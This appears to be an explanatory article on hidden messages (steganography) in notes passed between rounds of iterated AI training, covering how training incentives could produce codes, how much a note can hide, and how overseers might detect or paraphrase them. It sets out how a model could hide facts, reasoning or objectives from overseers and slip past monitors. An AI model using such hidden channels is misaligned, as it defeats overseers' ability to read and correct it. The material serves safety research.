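# Hidden messages in the notes passed between rounds of iterated AI training

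## What iterated training is and why notes pass between its rounds

Iterated training builds an AI system in rounds. In each round, a model, or a person working with a model's help, spends a limited time on a task and then writes a note, such as a summary, a plan or a list of findings. The next round starts from that note and ends with a new one. Notes are ordinary text, so people can read them, and several proposals for safe AI depend on people doing so. But a note might also carry information that human readers miss and the next model picks up.

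The writer of a note is whoever produces it, and the reader is whoever continues the work from it. Both are usually models. Notes are needed because work periods are short. A person has limited time, a language model can take in only so much text at once, and an overseer can check only so much. Current products run into the same limits. For instance, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes software that resets a model's working text partway through a long job, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as it neared its text limit.

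### Why imitate people for short periods

Imitation means training a model to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. The main alternative is to reward results and let the model find its own way to a high score, but scores rarely match exactly what the designers want. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn that even a reward that rarely differs from the designers' real goal can lead to very bad outcomes.

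Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the boldest case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A model that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, so training a model to resemble people should lead it away from that outcome.

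Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a hypothetical goal-directed process inside the imitator that hijacks its output. Part of their reply is that such a process would have seen its choices affect only a brief computation inside a machine, so it would have no simple reason to believe that they affect the outside world. This reply seems to apply better to a single prediction than to a chain of notes, because what a model writes in one round shapes the input to the next. For a chain, the reply works only if the training signal doesn't depend on those later effects.

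*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2022) proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator acting throughout, its likelihood under the imitator has an upper bound. After the first round of an iterated scheme, though, the demonstrator is a person plus an earlier model, so how reassuring the bound is depends on how that pair would behave.

Imitation training uses short periods because researchers can collect many samples of what people do in ten minutes but hardly any of what they do in ten years, and because a short piece of work is easier to check. The hope was to start with a weak system whose intentions people could accept, and to make it stronger without changing those intentions. Some researchers doubt this starting point, since a person given vastly more power might do great harm even by their own standards. According to Cohen and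 colleagues, all leading language models start from a purely predictive base and then learn from reward, with a penalty for straying too far from that base. The case for imitation therefore covers the base but little of the reward training that follows.

### Amplification and distillation

A model trained to imitate what a person does in ten minutes can at best match a person with ten minutes. Amplification is the proposed way past that limit. It builds a stronger system from many calls to a weaker model, and the next model is then trained to imitate the stronger system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses Amplify^H(X) to denote a human expert H working with several copies of the current model X. H splits a question into subquestions, sends each to X, reads the subanswers and composes an answer. Distillation then trains X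 to give the whole team's answer in a single step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a shorter definition, in which Amp(M) is the procedure where a human answers a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification is repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

A toy task used by Christiano and colleagues illustrates the steps. A rule sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two sent to the same number. The task is to find where a number lands after the rule is applied k times. Suppose the rule sends 5 to 12, 12 to 40, 40 to 7 and 7 to 31, and the person can look up only one application at a time.

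1. In the first round the model answers at random, so the person ignores it and looks up single applications. The model trains on those answers and learns that 5 goes to 12.
2. In the second round the question is where 5 lands after two applications. The person asks the model for one application to 5 and gets 12, then asks for one application to 12 and gets 40. The person answers 40, and the model trains on the question and that answer.
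3. In the third round the question covers four applications. The person asks for two applications to 5 and gets 40, then for two applications to 40 and gets 31. The answer is 31.

Each round doubles the number of applications the model can handle. By the seventh round it can handle 64, the largest case in the experiment, though the person has never dealt with more than two subquestions at a time.

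In the actual experiment, Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. They trained a second model, H′, to predict the human's choices, and H′ then produced the training data. Across five tasks, the system needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions.

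Text passes between rounds at several points in this loop. X, trained in earlier rounds, writes subanswers that go to the human or to H′. The finished question and answer become training data for the next X, and the full transcript, including the subanswers, becomes training data for H′. A model therefore does much of the reading that the scheme nominally assigns to a person. This didn't matter for secrecy in the toy tasks, because every answer was a single value and the writer had no words to choose. The results show that the loop can learn over many small improvements, but they have no bearing on hidden messages. If answers were a paragraph long, there would be room for hidden content at every point where text passes between rounds.

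### What notes carry and what they lose

Work can also pass from one worker to the next in a chain. Ought, a research organisation, tried this with 103 volunteer programmers between September and November 2018. They worked on mathematical programming problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player had ten minutes, with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, before someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The players started 40 problems and solved four, working a total of 48 hours. Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, but it had not compared the two rigorously.

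Progress seems to have depended largely on the quality of the notes. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole ten minutes reading. The same player got furthest when someone had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to mark up their notes with brackets and strikethroughs to show newcomers what to skip, and some spent their turn tidying.

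The longest chain ran to 41 players and failed, probably in part because one wrong line of code survived to the end. Nobody had hidden the line, which sat in a shared editor, but no player found it in ten minutes. Evidently, content can pass unnoticed through dozens of rounds without being encoded if every reader is short of time and builds on what is there. But the players shared an aim and nobody trained them between turns, so the relay is evidence about lost and unchecked information, not about concealment.

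OpenAI trained a system with a similar flow of text to summarise whole novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The system was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. It summarised short passages, then groups of consecutive summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. When it worked on a later passage, it also saw as many earlier summaries as would fit. Each summary was meant to be five to ten times shorter than its source, with a cap of 128 to 384 tokens. People who had read the books gave more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

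The summaries lost much information from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". Such errors compounded at each level. Wu and colleagues also expected the summaries to miss slow developments, such as a resentment that builds through details too minor to include in any one summary.

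Two features of Wu and colleagues' design matter for hidden messages. They settled on a single model for every level, so writer and reader were the same network or close relatives. They also rewarded each summary only for how well it summarized the text directly in front of the model, with no reward flowing to or from other summaries. A training signal that depends only on an overseer's judgement of the current step is called step approval. Outcome reward instead depends on how the whole task turned out, including what later rounds did with the note, so it could in principle reward a writer for hiding something useful. Wu and colleagues did not look for hidden content, so their system is a precedent only for writing notes from other notes over several levels.

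### The prisoners and their warden

Steganography is the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking one, so that observers do not know it is there. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) contrasts it with cryptography, which conceals a message's content but not its existence. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard example in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, Willie. If Willie detects anything encrypted, he puts them in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. The usual assumption is that Willie knows the general method and that only a secret key shared by the prisoners protects them.

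Simmons was thinking of a real problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles were there without revealing where they were. This case is arguably closer to iterated training than the prison is, because both sides had agreed to the channel and worried about what else the other's equipment could secretly send through it.

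A warden may only read the messages that pass, or may also alter them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the meaning but destroyed anything hidden in the choice of word. A paraphraser, a separate and usually more trusted model that rewrites a note before the reader sees it, works on the same principle.

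Unlike Alice and Bob, who intend to deceive Willie and arranged a key beforehand, models might pass hidden messages without intending to or arranging anything. This could happen if training happened to give the writer a habit of wording and the reader a matching habit of response.

### A fact, a step of reasoning, an objective

The hidden content of a note is its payload. The simplest payload is a fact, such as the answer to a test question that the writer has seen but the reader will not see. Another is a step of reasoning that a model writes in a form people cannot read, which researchers call encoded reasoning. For example, the models in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) replaced strings that training penalised in their written reasoning with other strings. The payload could also be an objective that changes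 what the reader tries to do, such as a preference for one supplier in every later plan.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) distinguish hidden communication, where one model writes and others decode, from encoded reasoning, where a model's text stays useful to the model itself. The distinction is less clear when notes pass between training rounds, because the model reading a note is often a later copy of the one that wrote it.

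Hidden objectives deserve separate treatment because they could leave the reader's scores unchanged for many rounds while affecting something nobody was measuring. A hidden fact or reasoning step, by contrast, helps the reader with its task, so its effect may show in the scores. An experiment in which models pass each other a hidden fact is therefore only partial evidence that they could pass on an objective.

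### Reading a note and training on it

A note can reach the next round as text that the model reads in its input, and its influence lasts as long as the text does. To last ten rounds this way, a payload must be rewritten ten times, with each reader recovering it and putting it into the next note. People can also be the readers. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a proposal related to amplification, a search optimises written instructions, for example on how to tell dog breeds apart, and people then follow them to label new pictures.

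The other route is training, in which developers adjust the next model's weights to fit notes or finished answers. Any influence can then outlast the text. The model does not have to decode a message as a reader would, because training may pick up patterns that no reader would notice. Rewriting a note before the next model reads it does not block this route if the original goes into the training data. Amplification uses both routes, since H or H′ reads the subanswers and the next X trains on the final answers. A safety result for one route does not automatically apply to the other.

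### What a hidden channel needs

A note can carry a hidden message to the next model only if four conditions hold. The writer must have something to convey beyond the visible text, and it must be free to choose among wordings with the same visible meaning. For example, "The test failed on large inputs" and "large inputs broke the test" report the same event, so the choice between them could signal something else. The next model must be able to decode the signal, and the overseer must be unable to.

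Anwar and colleagues make the last two conditions precise. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. A text is steganographic when it helps the receiver more than it helps the sentinel, and the difference is called the steganographic gap. Whether a text is steganographic therefore depends on who reads it, who oversees, and which task the auditor scores. A note in French would have a gap if the receiver knew French and the sentinel did not, although no warden would mistake it for an innocent letter in English. Simmons's prisoners needed their messages to look innocent. This definition drops that requirement in exchange for something an auditor can measure.

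The more closely a model resembles the one that wrote a note, the more easily it can pick up a hidden message in it. A later copy of the same model may respond to the writer's habits without any agreed key. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* proposes training a network to write notes that also resemble those of a separately trained network. The two networks would hide extra information in different forms, so this training should favour the part of the notes that people can understand.

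The overseer's condition may change over the rounds, because amplification makes X stronger while H stays the same. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore pairs imitative amplification with checks on M by Amp(M), so that the human overseer has the model's help. This helps against a payload the human could not find alone, provided the assisting model reports it. If the assistant is a copy of the model that wrote the note, it may well be able to decode the note, but the overseer still depends on it to report what it finds.

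## Arguments that training would, or would not, put hidden content into notes

A model could start hiding content in its notes without planning to, if training happened to favour notes with hidden content. Whether training would favour them depends mostly on what developers reward. Most of the arguments predate the experiments with language models, so they rest on reasoning and small invented examples.

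### What an overseer cannot detect, it cannot reward

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind amplification, drew attention to the informed oversight problem, which is that an overseer has trouble rewarding good work when the worker knows something about it that the overseer does not. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the problem using two agents. Agent A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y) from a stronger agent B, which really cares about a different quantity, U(y). If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make, A earns the most reward by doing what B wants. But B can be smarter than A and still estimate U(y) less well, because A may have thought of things while producing y that B did not.

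In one example, B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but cannot tell them from cat pictures with hidden messages. B therefore has to give both kinds the same score, so A gains nothing by leaving the message out. Similarly, if an overseer cannot tell whether a note's wording carries a hidden message, no reward based on the overseer's judgement can favour notes without one.

The worker can sometimes solve the problem by explaining itself. If A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, B may not be able to tell whether the numbers fit a full solution, but A can show the rest. A comment on the Arbital entry points out that hidden messages are harder. Decoding a message proves that it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture or a note contains none.

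B could look at A's reasoning as well as its output, but then B has to understand how A works inside. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* suggests adding a reward for randomness, since the problem arises partly because A can choose among several outputs that B rates equally. For notes, the wording would have to be random for each set of facts the writer might have seen. Otherwise, a writer could choose between two wordings according to the answer to a yes-or-no question, and if half the answers were yes, an auditor who counted wordings across many notes would still find an even split.

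Saunders sketched a small test of the problem in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. An agent produces a representation of some data and trains its own network to extract information from it. The overseer can run a copy of that network to find out how much information it is missing, but the agent decides how much noise to add to the copy. Saunders expected this setup to show the problem in practice.

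Informed oversight explains why training might fail to remove hidden content. It doesn't explain why the content would appear in the first place.

### Ray's argument that selection is enough

In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), Ray argues that two conditions are enough for steganography to arise. The first is that the model can word the same content in different ways. "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack" mean roughly the same thing, and punctuation, word order and sentence structure can also vary. The second is pressure to succeed at a task with several steps. Neither condition requires the model to intend deception or to have any idea what an overseer can see.

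Ray uses "chain of thought" broadly, for any system whose output returns to it as input, so the argument also applies to notes passed between rounds. Ray's example is a system that sees some useful information only at the first step. Training repeats the following loop.

1. The model produces many chains of text.
2. Developers score each chain by how well it did on the task.
3. They add the successful chains to the training data.
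4. They train the model on a sample of those chains.
5. They also penalise the model for moving away from the original model it started from.

At first, the variation in wording is random. By chance, some of it correlates with the useful information in chains that succeed. Training on those chains strengthens the correlation, and the penalty pushes it towards the wording choices that are penalized least.

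A small calculation shows how this could build up. Suppose a writer has seen a yes-or-no answer that the reader will need. It opens its note with either "The test failed on large inputs" or "Large inputs broke the test", at first choosing at random. The reader has to guess the answer, and by chance it guesses yes 52 per cent of the time after "failed" and no 52 per cent of the time after "broke". Developers keep the chains where the guess was right and train both models on them.

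Among the kept chains where the answer was yes, 52 per cent contain "failed", so the writer picks up a slight habit that matches the reader's. On the next pass the two habits reinforce each other and the figure rises to 54 per cent. If training reproduces the kept chains exactly, the figure then goes to 58, 65, 78, 93 and 99 per cent. The reader's accuracy is only about 55 per cent after four passes but 99 per cent after seven. If the first accident had gone the other way, the two models would have ended up with the opposite code.

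Real training would be slower and might never reach the same result. The calculation leaves out the penalty and assumes enough chains for a 2-point lean to stand out from the noise. It also assumes that the reader has no other way to find the answer. If the reader could work it out, most successes would come from good work, and selection would reinforce the code less. To measure such effects, Ray proposed giving a model hidden information at the first step only, then seeing how much its score improves at different penalty strengths.

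### Does the penalty for odd wording prevent this?

The penalty in Ray's loop uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. A commenter on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* objected that a model can't hide a message without raising this penalty. If the original model used two phrases equally often and the trained model always uses one of them, the penalty rises, even though the two phrases mean the same thing to a human reader.

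Ray agreed, but answered that hiding content adds the least divergence where the original model was about equally likely to use different wordings. If it used each of the example note's two openings half the time, a writer that chooses between them according to the answer adds 1 bit of divergence per note. If the original model used "failed" 99 per cent of the time, the same code adds about 3.3 bits on average, because each use of the rare wording adds 6.6. Training that balances the penalty against success should therefore tend to produce codes where the original wording varied most evenly. Whether a code is worth even 1 bit of divergence depends on how heavily developers weight the penalty. Ray added that any training for better performance raises the divergence somewhat, so a rise caused by hidden content would not stand out.

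The commenter thought the effect would probably be the opposite. Grammar is more predictable to language models than ideas are, so changing what a note is about may incur a smaller penalty than changing how it is phrased. If so, training would mostly produce visible changes in content. The commenter also suggested a heavier penalty on punctuation, common function words and choices between synonyms. Ray found this interesting but doubted that a comparison with the original model could show why the wording had changed. Ray thought experiments would settle these questions better than more argument.

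Cohen and colleagues give a separate reason not to rely on the penalty. They consider an idealised original model, one that imitates trusted people by weighing every computable explanation of their behaviour and favouring simple ones. They prove that once something unprecedented happens, some policy gets as close as desired to the highest possible score while its divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. Up to a change of units, the limit is

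K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the scoring rule, E is the unprecedented event, and d is a small constant. The remaining term, vξ, is the target score v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far. The limit does not depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. In a new situation, a cautious imitator can't rule out simple behaviour that people would never choose, and reward training can exploit that uncertainty.

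The theorem isn't about hidden messages, and an ideal imitator of this kind cannot be computed. But Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with reward and found signs of the same effect, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. If hidden content were part of the best-scoring way to do an unfamiliar task, a moderate penalty might not prevent it.

### Why hide something useful instead of saying it?

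Another commenter on Ray's post asked why a model would hide what it could simply write down. If it has the answer at the first step, it can give it and stop, and if it has a relevant fact, it can state it for the next step. Openness looks easier for both writer and reader. This seems a strong objection for ordinary notes, where the overseer, writer and reader all gain from a clear report.

Ray replied that most questions of any importance take several steps, so the writer often can't just finish the job. The penalty might also be larger for an open statement than for a hidden one, because a newly coined term or a thought experiment may be less likely under the original model than an ordinary sentence with a slightly unusual choice of words. Ray called this second argument more speculative, and expected models to reason mostly in the open when the evidence and the reasoning are straightforward.

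Hiding content has a clearer advantage when the overseer penalises stating it openly. The models in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* replaced forbidden strings with others because the task still required the reasoning those strings expressed. A writer that has seen an answer key has a similar incentive to disguise the answers if the overseer marks down any note that quotes them. A lack of space can also favour hiding, even when nothing is forbidden, because giving a second meaning to words the note already needs takes up no extra room.

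The same commenter gave an example that combines lack of space with unequal access. A model reads a passage and takes notes, then answers comprehension questions from the notes alone. When it takes the notes, it doesn't know which details the questions will cover. Any extra detail it can encode in its choice of words might raise its score, so the commenter thought hidden content was likely. This setup is almost the same as passing a note between two training rounds, except that it has only one handover.

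In the commenter's version for amplification, the hidden content is in the wording of subquestions. Suppose a person wants to know whether a city should build a bridge, and one subquestion asks what steel will cost next year. The scheme depends on an honest answer about steel. If the subquestion's wording also signals the original question, the model that answers can adjust its estimate to suit the decision about the bridge. A person writing subquestions by hand has little reason to include such a signal. The risk grows when the subquestions come from a model such as H′, which learns to predict the human's choices, and that model's training depends on the final answer.

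Later experiments support the worry about hidden messages more than the worry about hidden reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models readily learn to hide a given message, but that hidden reasoning is much harder for them. Nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model.

### Four ways to train the same note

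The example note's two openings make training signals easier to compare. The writer has seen that the answer is yes. The overseer marks the writer down for stating this in the note, but gives the same score whether the note begins with "failed" or "broke".

Training a model to imitate human notes discourages a code. If people choose between the two openings without regard to the answer, the best prediction is an even split. A model that used "failed" 90 per cent of the time for yes and 10 per cent for no would predict the human notes worse, and its average error would rise from 1 bit to about 1.7 bits. This protection depends on where the notes come from. People's phrasing can reveal what they know or how they feel, and an imitator will copy that too. In amplification the person has a model's help, so sentences written by the model may enter the notes that the next model imitates. *RLHF could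 make GPTs' thoughts hard to decipher* raises the same concern about training data in general, since later models can learn an encoding once encoded text enters the data.

Training a model to imitate notes selected for success can push it towards a code, for the reasons Ray gives. Each step of training is still imitation, but the selection adds information about what the reader did later. Even notes written by people can start the process if developers keep only those that led to a right answer, because the filter favours any wording that happened to help the reader. The push is weak when success rarely depends on the hidden fact.

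Outcome reward encourages hidden content more directly. The writer is rewarded when the reader gets the answer right, so training makes the wording that preceded a success more likely. Training can also use failures, which Ray's selection discards. In the example, the overseer's rule reduces the reward for the open statement, while the hidden one still earns full reward. Ray expected systems trained on their final results to optimise for hidden content directly.

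Under step approval, both openings get the same score, and the reader's later success never affects the writer's training. A code may still arise by accident, but nothing reinforces it. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, the host Daniel Filan described tampering with a reward as an investment that brings a benefit later. Training that judges each action on its merits at the time gives a model little reason to make such an investment. Researchers have tried step approval in an experiment with loan applications. However, Artem Karpov doesn't count what the model in that experiment learned under ordinary reward as true steganography.

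Step approval does not remove a code that is already present, since the overseer is in the same position as B with the cat pictures. Step approval can also turn into outcome reward by accident. An overseer prefers notes that will help the next round, and might estimate this by giving a note to a model and checking whether the model solves the task. The note's score then includes the value of anything that model can decode from it. An overseer who takes advice from a copy of the writer may have a milder form of this problem if the copy recommends notes that it finds unusually easy to use.

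Selection for success and outcome reward both favour hidden content, and they favour it more when the hidden fact is more valuable or stating it openly carries a greater disadvantage. This is true whether there is one handover or fifty. Over many rounds, the outcome may depend on dozens of notes, which makes it harder for training to single out the wording that helped. But a code that does become established can be useful at every handover. The arguments don't show which effect is larger.

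### Where a hidden objective could come from

Selection can favour a hidden fact because it can help the reader succeed, but a hidden objective need not help with the task at all. Some model in the chain must also first have an objective that its developers did not intend, and whether a model that imitates people could acquire one is disputed.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible model trained to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning process. The model is unlikely to learn that process exactly, and its version might pursue goals that people don't have. For example, a person may plan only a few steps ahead or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns to plan without those limits. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and noted that small errors in imitation may be harmless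 and that developers could choose models less prone to learning to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a good imitator has to account for all the human data. Unlimited planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, but it predicts different behaviour, because no person has ever secured a goal by taking over the world first. A model capable enough to take over the world should also be capable enough to distinguish the two. They also consider a model that learns the optimal rule only for the few situations where people happened to act optimally. They think this is a clumsy explanation of the whole dataset, and that training should favour the simpler explanation that people plan in a human way in every situation.

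Krueger thought this was a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. In an online discussion with Cohen, Krueger pictured a neural network as learning through a series of sudden insights, each followed by corrections. The network might discover planning first and learn the human limits on planning only later, with a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter's argument is strongest for a fully trained imitator. In an iterated scheme, though, each round's model writes notes, so if developers stop training too early, an imperfect model might influence its successors through its notes.

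Cohen and Hutter also consider the worry that part of a network might have its own goal and imitate people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged until it can act on that goal. They argue that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the goal-directed part can only approve that answer, which they consider a trivial task. Training should therefore put the network's capacity to better use and gradually remove the goal.

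That reasoning fits a writer trained only to imitate human notes. It is less reassuring under outcome reward, where a part of the network that pursues its own goal could raise the score and so be reinforced. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation, so the debate does not settle whether notes from models that also had reward training could carry a hidden objective. Even a model that had one could pass it on only if it had a way to express it in a note and a successor adopted it.

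### Rewriting notes and exchanging readers

In 2022, Hoagy Cunningham expected that a system that had to turn its internal state into written notes and then continue from them would have a strong incentive to put extra information into the notes. Cunningham proposed two defences, one of which is a separate paraphrasing model called the Synonymizer. Tests of paraphrasing can show how well this defence works in practice.

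The other defence has two separately trained models respond to each other's notes, on the assumption that they would not share a code. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* warns against training the pair together only for success, because they would eventually settle on a shared code. It recommends also penalising each model for any stretch of text that the other model, or an earlier saved version of itself, would have been unlikely to write. Longer notes also incur a larger penalty, so a model should score best by leaving out passages that serve only to carry hidden content.

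The assumption that separate models will use different codes may not hold. Cunningham conceded that both models might find the same natural ways to hide information, but hoped that different training data would make this less likely. *how dangerous is encoded reasoning* describes more generally how two parties with no shared key can still look for a choice that each expects the other to make by default. Two models trained on much the same internet text might do this fairly often. Separate training also gives less protection if developers later fine-tune both models on successful notes from the pair.

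The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* identify a limit that affects rewriting more directly. The center ran a contest for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, and Cunningham was among the prizewinners. Many entries proposed rewarding a model for answers that were useful to a second AI. The center first objected that a model could vary its phrasing to pass on extra information. Removing everything but the meaning from the answers would deal with that, as would asking only questions with few possible answers.

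The Alignment Research Center's harder objection is that a note's meaning can itself carry a hidden message. When people don't know the answer to a question, a model can answer it either way and use its choice as a signal. The center's example is claims about the dark side of the moon. Requiring consistent answers and avoiding irrelevant questions both help, but the model keeps some freedom wherever the evidence is unclear. A note might say that the sorting step is a more promising lead than the memory limit when nobody has checked either. A good paraphraser will preserve that claim and whatever it signals. Using such claims as a code may be too hard to compute in many cases, and the center called it an additional pessimistic assumption that a model could do so.

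Ray accepted that the defences Cunningham listed might help but thought it premature to work on them before anyone had shown and measured the problem. Cunningham agreed that it was very important to demonstrate the problem and had not yet done any proper tests.

*Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* also acknowledges a weakness in the two-model plan. The special training may remove hidden content from the notes but leave the internal machinery that produced it largely in place. Once developers return to training the models just to pass on information, the models may very quickly start hiding content again. In an iterated scheme that trains a new model each round, every return to ordinary training would be another chance for the hiding to return. Cunningham suggested running both kinds of training at once and regularly updating the saved versions used for comparison, though developers would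 still need to find the right balance between the two kinds of training.

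## How much a note can hide, and what a length limit changes

Even where training favours hidden content, a note can hold only a limited amount of it. Information theory, the mathematics of measuring information, provides a way to calculate that limit, and related work in cryptography describes how well an overseer could detect the hidden content. A 300-word progress note, for example, is about 400 tokens, or 1.8 kilobytes of text.

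### Counting the payload in bits

The payload of a note is the mutual information between a secret and the note. If S is the secret and N is the note,

I(S; N) = H(S) − H(S | N).

H(S) is the reader's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the note, and H(S | N) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with even odds. In the earlier example, if the writer always opens with "failed" for yes and "broke" for no, the reader's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the payload is 1 bit. If the writer follows the code only 90 per cent of the time, the payload is about 0.53 bits.

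*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity in its definition of steganography, which requires the mutual information between the secret and what the receiver decodes to be above zero. A receiver can never decode more about the secret than the note contains, so the payload is an upper limit on what any reader could learn. That suits iterated training, where later models may read better than current ones.

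The measure also counts answers the writer states openly. To count only hidden content, the overseer has to hold the visible meaning fixed and measure only what the wording adds. The payload is also an average, so a low value doesn't mean that every note carries few bits. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) estimates the payload from how often a decoder recovers a whole message. If the messages are 30 bits long and one in ten arrives intact, the paper's formula gives about 2.5 bits per text, although one text in ten delivers all 30.

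The security researcher Ross Anderson suggested an upper limit for a similar case in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, where he imagines spies using a news agency as cover. The agency has to report events fairly truthfully, but it has some freedom in how it does so. The most it can hide is H(E) − H(M), the variation among the permitted encodings minus the variation among the reports themselves. For a note, this difference is the free choice of wording.

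It is uncertain how many bits per token a typical note can hide. As an illustration, at half a bit per token, a 300-word note (about 400 tokens) could hide 200 bits, enough for the answers to 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

Roger and Greenblatt's measurements allow a rough check on this assumption. They found that Llama2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, had about 783 bits of choice in an average answer of 1,274 bytes to general instructions, and 521 bits in 807 bytes on mathematics questions. At those rates, a 1.8-kilobyte note would contain about 1,100 bits, covering both what to say and how to word it. The 200 bits assumed for wording would be a little under a fifth of that total.

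Newer models may have less room to hide a message. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how many next tokens are effectively open to a model. Alignment tuning, the training that makes a model more helpful and safe, typically cuts that number by a factor of 2 to 5. At the beginning of a text it can fall from 12 to 1.2, which is about 0.26 bits per token. A note that predictable throughout would have only about 105 bits of choice, so an estimate of 200 bits for wording alone would be far too high. A model can gain more room by departing from its usual habits, but at a greater risk of detection.

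Paraphrasing the note reduces the room for a hidden message much further. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, the best paraphrasing left at most about 3 bits per kilobyte. For the example note, this is about 5 bits, enough to pick one of 32 options.

### An overseer who only reads

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security for hidden messages. It uses relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. Let C be the distribution of innocent texts and W the distribution of texts that carry hidden messages. The system is secure to within ε bits if

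D(C ‖ W) ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if ε is zero.

Suppose a detector never flags an innocent text but misses a fraction β of the texts with hidden messages. The relative entropy between its verdicts on the two kinds of text is log₂(1/β). Because the verdicts depend only on the texts, this can't exceed the relative entropy between the texts themselves, which is at most ε. So β is at least 2^−ε. The detector therefore misses at least 93 per cent of texts with hidden messages when ε is 0.1 bits, at least half when ε is 1 bit, and all of them when ε is zero.

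More rounds can help an overseer who keeps every note. If the notes are independent and each differs from innocent notes by 0.1 bits, 50 of them together differ by 5 bits, and the guaranteed miss rate falls from 93 per cent to about 3 per cent. Anderson similarly argued that the more text a warden sees, the better the warden can estimate its statistics and the less a prisoner can safely alter. To stay hidden for many rounds, a writer must therefore hide less in each note, unless its code is perfectly secure. According to Motwani and colleagues, perfectly secure methods exist, but the writer and reader must share a random key that they use only once. The writer must also be able to calculate the probabilities of innocent text.

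Cachin's definition allows the detector unlimited computing power, which no real overseer has. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, gives a version for detectors with limited computing power, stated as a game.

1. The warden studies as many innocent texts as it likes. It knows the hiding method but not the secret key.
2. It chooses messages and sends them to a black box. The box either hides each message in a text or ignores it and returns an innocent text of the same length.
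3. The warden guesses which kind of box it has.

The warden's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "hidden" for one box and how often it does so for the other. A method is secure if every warden with a realistic amount of computing time has at most a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as the key gets longer.

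By this standard, secure hiding is possible if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist. If they do, and the writer and reader share a key, no general method of reading notes can catch every possible code. Models that pick up a habit of wording through training may have nothing as good as a key. Their developers also have the weights that store the habit, although finding it there could be hard.

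The proof assumes that the writer can draw innocent texts at will, each independent of the last. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human may be unable to do this, and that a real warden would exploit it. A language model comes much closer to meeting the assumption, because software can run it from the same starting text any number of times. In a longer version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford also prove that anyone who can hide messages securely must be able to produce convincing innocent texts. Training a model to imitate human notes gives it this ability, though not a reason to use it.

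The longer version also gives a limit for general-purpose methods, which work without a detailed description of innocent text. Such a method cannot securely hide more bits in a block of text than the logarithm of the number of drafts it tries. Hiding 5 bits in one block takes about 32 drafts, and hiding 200 would take 2^200 drafts, so a long message has to be split across many blocks. A language model that uses its own word probabilities may be able to avoid this limit.

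The probability of the single most likely note also limits how much can be hidden. If a model writes exactly the same note a quarter of the time, a general-purpose method can securely hide at most 2 bits per note, however varied the other notes are. Predictable notes are therefore safer than their average variety suggests.

### An overseer who also rewrites

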